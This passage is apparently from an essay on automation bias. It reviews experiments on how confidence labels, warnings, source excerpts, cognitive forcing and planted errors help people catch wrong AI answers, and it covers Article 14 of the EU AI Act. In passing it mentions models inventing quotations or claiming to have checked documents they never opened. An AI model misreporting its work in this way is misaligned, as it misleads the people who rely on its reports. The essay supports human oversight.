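With the delay, users avoid 6 errors but reject 24 more right answers, the split expected if they had chosen the 30 extra rejections at random. An experiment that used only wrong answers would show the one-third fall in overreliance but not the extra rejections of right answers. The delay is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A measure that helped users tell right answers from wrong ones might instead lower acceptance to 85% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones. Users would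 then avoid 10 errors and reject only 4 more right answers.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, counted both kinds of mistake. They analysed 397 Americans' answers to five-option logic questions from a law-school admission test and to questions about how many beans were in a jar. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about as often as it was right, and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer, with the doubtful words highlighted, or with the final answer left out, so that they had to work it out from the argument.

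The table gives the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Leaving out the answer clearly reduced overreliance, and so did highlighting. Both also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, but that could be due to chance, since each row is based on fewer than 200 answers. Only the disclaimer improved both figures.

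On the bean questions, leaving out the answer worked much like the delay in the invented example. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was helpful, and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful.

### Wording that expresses doubt

An assistant that writes "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 30 days" instead of just "30 days" gives the tenant a cue to check. In September 2023, researchers tested such wording by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

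People in this group agreed with an estimated 48% of wrong answers that began with a phrase expressing doubt, compared with 56% of those that didn't. Their agreement with right answers fell only from 92% to 89%. The researchers added the phrase at random, so people couldn't have used it to identify the wrong answers. It seems to have prompted them to check, since they reported doing a web search for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. An impersonal phrase ("It's unclear, but it seems") lowered agreement with wrong answers by more, from 67% to 52%, but also lowered agreement with right ones from 95% to 83%.

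Much of the overreliance remained. People who had no AI gave the same wrong answers only 35% of the time.

Warren, Eser and colleagues ran a much larger test of confidence labels in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Many people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase like "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

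On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. By coincidence, right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence labels changed ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

These figures show why the confidence shown has to match the model's accuracy. If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the gap between their ratings would roughly double, to 0.3 points, and if the labels were always reversed, the gap would disappear. This assumes that the two effects add together, as they roughly did in the experiment. Steyvers and colleagues likewise estimated that wording matched to a model's confidence would help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

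Even the larger gap would be small, but participants in the experiment had no decision to make and nothing to lose. The labels may affect people more if they have to act on an answer, or less if they have already seen hundreds of labels.

A percentage can also mislead people who misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One thought a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A tenant who reads "85% confident" this way will check less than one who sees no number.

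Developers also have a commercial reason to leave out expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the human preferences that developers use to train models and found that people are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Asking models to state their confidence wasn't a reliable solution. On average, 47% of their confident answers were wrong, though current models may do much better.

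### Marking doubtful passages and showing disagreement

A label on a whole answer doesn't tell the tenant which part to check. Highlighting does, but only if it marks the parts that are likely to be false. Bo and colleagues coloured words by the probability GPT-4o gave them as it wrote, using strong red below about 37% and pink below about 61%. But a word can have a low probability just because the model could have put the same thing another way. The "30" in a wrong notice period might have a high probability because so many contracts say 30 days.

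People who saw this highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. Other kinds of highlighting may work better. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Do and colleagues in which colour-coding answers by factuality made them easier to validate but also increased trust.

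Another way to find doubtful answers is to have the model answer the same question several times. If three attempts give 60 days and two give 30, the assistant can show the tenant both figures. Disagreement between attempts would also help a reader like Ruth choose which answers to check. If 20 of her 100 answers are wrong, checking 20 at random would catch 4 errors on average. If repeated attempts disagreed on 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, checking those 20 would catch 12 errors.

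An interface can ask a model the same question several times and show users where the answers disagree. This takes several times as much computing as a single answer, and it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. The best evidence that disagreement helps people comes from the debates run by Khan and colleagues, but in those debates one side always argued for the correct answer, whereas repeated attempts by one model may never produce it.

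Users seldom look for disagreement themselves. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways of verifying answers. The assistant would probably have to make the comparison for them.

### Why general warnings do little

A notice that an assistant can make mistakes looks the same above a right answer and a wrong one, so users can't tell from it which answers to check. It can help only if the user can spot the error once reminded to look. Most users already know that chatbots make mistakes, and people learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

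Short experiments have nevertheless found some benefit. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people each rate the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Some answers were true (the sun seen from space is white), some subtly false (it is pale violet) and some blatantly false (it is neon green). For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might be inaccurate.

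The warning lowered the average rating of subtle falsehoods from 3.29 to 3.13 and of blatant ones from 2.56 to 2.30, while true answers stayed at about 4.0. It slightly improved people's ability to tell true answers from false ones without making them suspicious of everything. But a warning that makes it easy to doubt a neon green sun doesn't help a tenant who knows nothing about contracts doubt "30 days".

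The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested also worked well on the logic questions. On the bean questions, it reduced the share of people who fully adopted unhelpful advice from 32% to 21%, but it may also have reduced full adoption of helpful advice, from 47% to 39%. Each participant received advice only four times, too few for people to get used to the disclaimer and start ignoring it, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the benefit would last. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon did not reduce trust in false health advice.

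A warning costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to remove one. The mistake would be to treat it as enough.

### Putting the evidence beside the claim

A designer can make checking so quick that even a slight doubt justifies it, rather than trying to make people more doubtful. Links don't do this very well, because people seldom open them, and those who do have to search a long page. An assistant that tells a tenant "30 days" could instead show the text of clause 14.2 beside that answer. The tenant would see the 60 in the clause without opening anything.

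Warren and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence opened within the page, for example from a dropdown button. Their interviewees also asked for short excerpts from sources. Khan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such excerpts improve judgement. The judges in their study could see which quotations a program had verified.

A program, rather than the model, should copy the passage from the contract, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as it can invent a court case. The screen should also separate the contract's words from the model's interpretation, because the reader can't tell which sentences are evidence when both appear in one smooth paragraph.

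Signs of evidence can't replace the source passage itself. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one group saw source icons and a phrase describing how far the sources agreed. All participants saw only a screenshot, so none could open a source. Yet this group gave the highest average rating for whether the chatbot provided enough information to judge its accuracy (3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the lowest-rated indicator).

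Worked calculations and programs that users can run also make an answer easy to check, consistent with Fok and Weld's argument. But such tools take work to build, and they give the reader a narrower view of the source. A reader who sees only clause 14.2 of a contract may be less likely to discover that clause 22 changes the notice period.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a question before they accept a machine's answer. The interface may ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, make them wait, or show the AI's advice only on request. For example, a tenant who has read the contract and typed "60" will notice the conflict when the assistant answers "30".

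In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several of these designs on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simpler designs that showed the AI's advice and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This is understandable, since people use an assistant to save effort, and these designs require some of that effort even when the assistant is right.

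Cognitive forcing also helped less with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they already tend to overrely on AI more than people who do.

People who write down their own answer before seeing an AI's advice can still accept wrong advice. Everyone in the study by Bo and colleagues answered first, yet they accepted 56% of the wrong advice on logic questions when it came in its ordinary form. No group saw the advice immediately, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped. It probably helps most when people can produce a reasonable answer themselves. A tenant who guesses a notice period without opening the contract has little reason to prefer the guess to the assistant's answer.

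An interface can also add a step after the answer, such as the compulsory verification button that Liao and Sundar tested. A button that opens the evidence is more useful than a prompt that only says "Are you sure?", because most people can click through the prompt without checking anything.

### Feedback and planted errors

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped people discount a bad adviser, but it also made them more willing to follow a good adviser's next error. Outside experiments, feedback often comes late.

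An organisation can give reviewers quicker feedback by planting errors in a system's output and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Ibrahim and colleagues propose studies with planted errors to measure how closely people's reliance on a system depends on whether its output is correct.

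Companies can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose a company plants 40 errors in a large batch of reports, and a reviewer catches 24 of them, or 60%, along with 6 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 6 / 0.6 = 10 real errors, and the reviewer missed 4. With only 40 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, which implies between 8 and 13 real errors. The range is wider still because the reviewer's finding exactly 6 real errors was partly chance.

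The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes. Changing a 60 to a 30 is easy, but a reviewer who has practised on wrong numbers may still miss an omitted clause. Planting too many errors could also make reviewers think the system is worse than it is and reject correct work. The company has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the report, and pay for the time reviewers spend on them.

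None of the experiments described so far tested planted errors as training for people who review AI output. The case for planting errors rests on the benefits of feedback and on their usefulness for measurement.

### Plainer answers

Designers can also remove features that make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest reducing typing indicators and word-by-word display in some settings, because these add to the illusion that a person is replying. An assistant could leave out compliments, sympathy and details that have no bearing on the question.

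Making answers shorter and less warm would probably lower trust more than it would help people tell right answers from wrong ones, since warmth and long explanations seem to raise trust in both. If people trust an assistant too much, this change would improve calibration, but it wouldn't help them find the errors.

The best-supported change is to remove phrases such as "it is evident that", which add nothing useful for the reader. Park and colleagues found that people were less likely to report errors when the same reasoning was worded confidently. An assistant also should not say "I've checked your contract" unless it has opened the contract.

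Cutting more can do harm. Explanations help people accept correct answers, and a short answer may leave out the exception the tenant needed. Someone who is blind or struggles to read may depend on spoken output, and a friendly tone may encourage an anxious person to ask a question.

The table compares the measures and the premises of the argument that they address.

| Measure | Premise addressed | Evidence | Cost |
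|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or labels that express doubt | 1, and 3 if they match accuracy | Reduces overreliance modestly; labels change ratings only slightly | People reject some right answers, and may misread percentages |
| Highlighting doubtful words | 2 | Mixed; depends on what the colour marks | Takes longer to read and makes good advice seem worse |
| Showing disagreement between answers | 2 and 3 | Indirect, from debates between models | More computing; repeated mistakes stay hidden |
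| General warning | 1 | Small benefits in short experiments | Very low, but people may stop noticing it |
| Source passage beside each claim | 4 | Good, though partly from other tasks | Building the tool; other relevant passages may go unread |
| Own answer before the AI's | 1 and 4 | Reduces overreliance compared with showing advice at once | Time, and users dislike it |
| Feedback on past answers | 3 and 4 | Strong for exposing a bad system | Often late; can increase reliance on the errors of a good system |
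| Planted errors | 4 | Indirect as training, useful as a measurement | Reviewers' time and the risk of leaving one in |
| Plainer presentation | 2 | Good for removing confident phrases, weaker for the rest | Lost explanations, comfort and accessibility |

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, refers to this problem by name. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

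Paragraph 4(b) of Article 14 covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. A provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of this possible tendency. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Other parts of the article require that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

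The article doesn't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those in education and asylum.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the product laws listed in Annex I.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

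Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't directly require anyone to prevent it. The duty in paragraph 4(b) falls on the company that supplies the system, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it, where workload and management also affect how people check. The bias would also be hard to prove in a particular case, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

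General warnings have small effects, so awareness by itself may achieve little. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a banner about automation bias would be a weak way to comply with the article as a whole. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining "effective" as a continuing challenge. Planted errors could form part of a test because the right answers are known. A regulator could measure what share of these errors overseers catch and how much correct work they reject.

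### A screen for approving an agent's report

Suppose a letting company has an AI agent read 100 tenancy agreements and report how much notice each tenant must give. A reviewer, Leila, must approve the report before the company writes to the tenants. The first version of her screen shows a table of notice periods, an "Approve" button and a well-written summary saying the agent has reviewed every agreement.

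Ten of the notice periods are wrong. Leila has an hour, and she needs three minutes to open each agreement and find the relevant clauses, so she can check 20. If she picks them at random, she will catch two errors on average.

The most useful change would be to put the relevant clause, copied from the agreement by a program, beside each notice period. If Leila needs 20 seconds to compare the two, she can check all 100 agreements in about 33 minutes. Suppose she finds seven of the ten errors this way. She misses the other three because the quoted clause is accurate but a later clause changes the period.

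The screen could also mark the agreements for which repeated runs of the agent gave different answers. If it marks nine, including two of the three remaining errors, Leila can use her last 27 minutes to read them properly. She would then have caught nine errors in total instead of two. The numbers are invented and assume that she notices every conflict she is shown, but the example shows why quick checks and well-chosen slow ones work better together. The experiments give good support for showing the passage but only indirect support for marking disagreement.

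A simple text search could help people find omissions by listing all the other clauses that contain the word "notice". Clause 22 would then appear even if the agent had ignored it. Omissions were the kind of fault that people were worst at finding in the study by Park and colleagues, though the study didn't test this remedy.

The screen could hide the agent's figure for five randomly chosen agreements until Leila has entered her own. This would add about 15 minutes and give her some direct experience of how often the agent is wrong. Doing it for all 100 would take five hours and make the agent pointless. The company could also plant two or three errors in each report, show Leila afterwards which ones she missed, and correct all the planted errors automatically before it sends any letters.

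The summary should state in neutral words how many agreements the agent's runs gave different results for, and leave out any claim that everything is in order. There is little evidence that this would help Leila find particular errors, but it has no downside. A warning that AI can make mistakes could stay at the bottom of the page. An overall score such as "94% confident" should appear only if the company has compared such scores with the agent's actual results and the screen explains what the number means.

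Nobody has tested this combination of features. The company could test it by randomly assigning reviewers to the old screen or the new one, with the same planted errors in both. It would need to count both the errors each group caught and the correct notice periods each group rejected.
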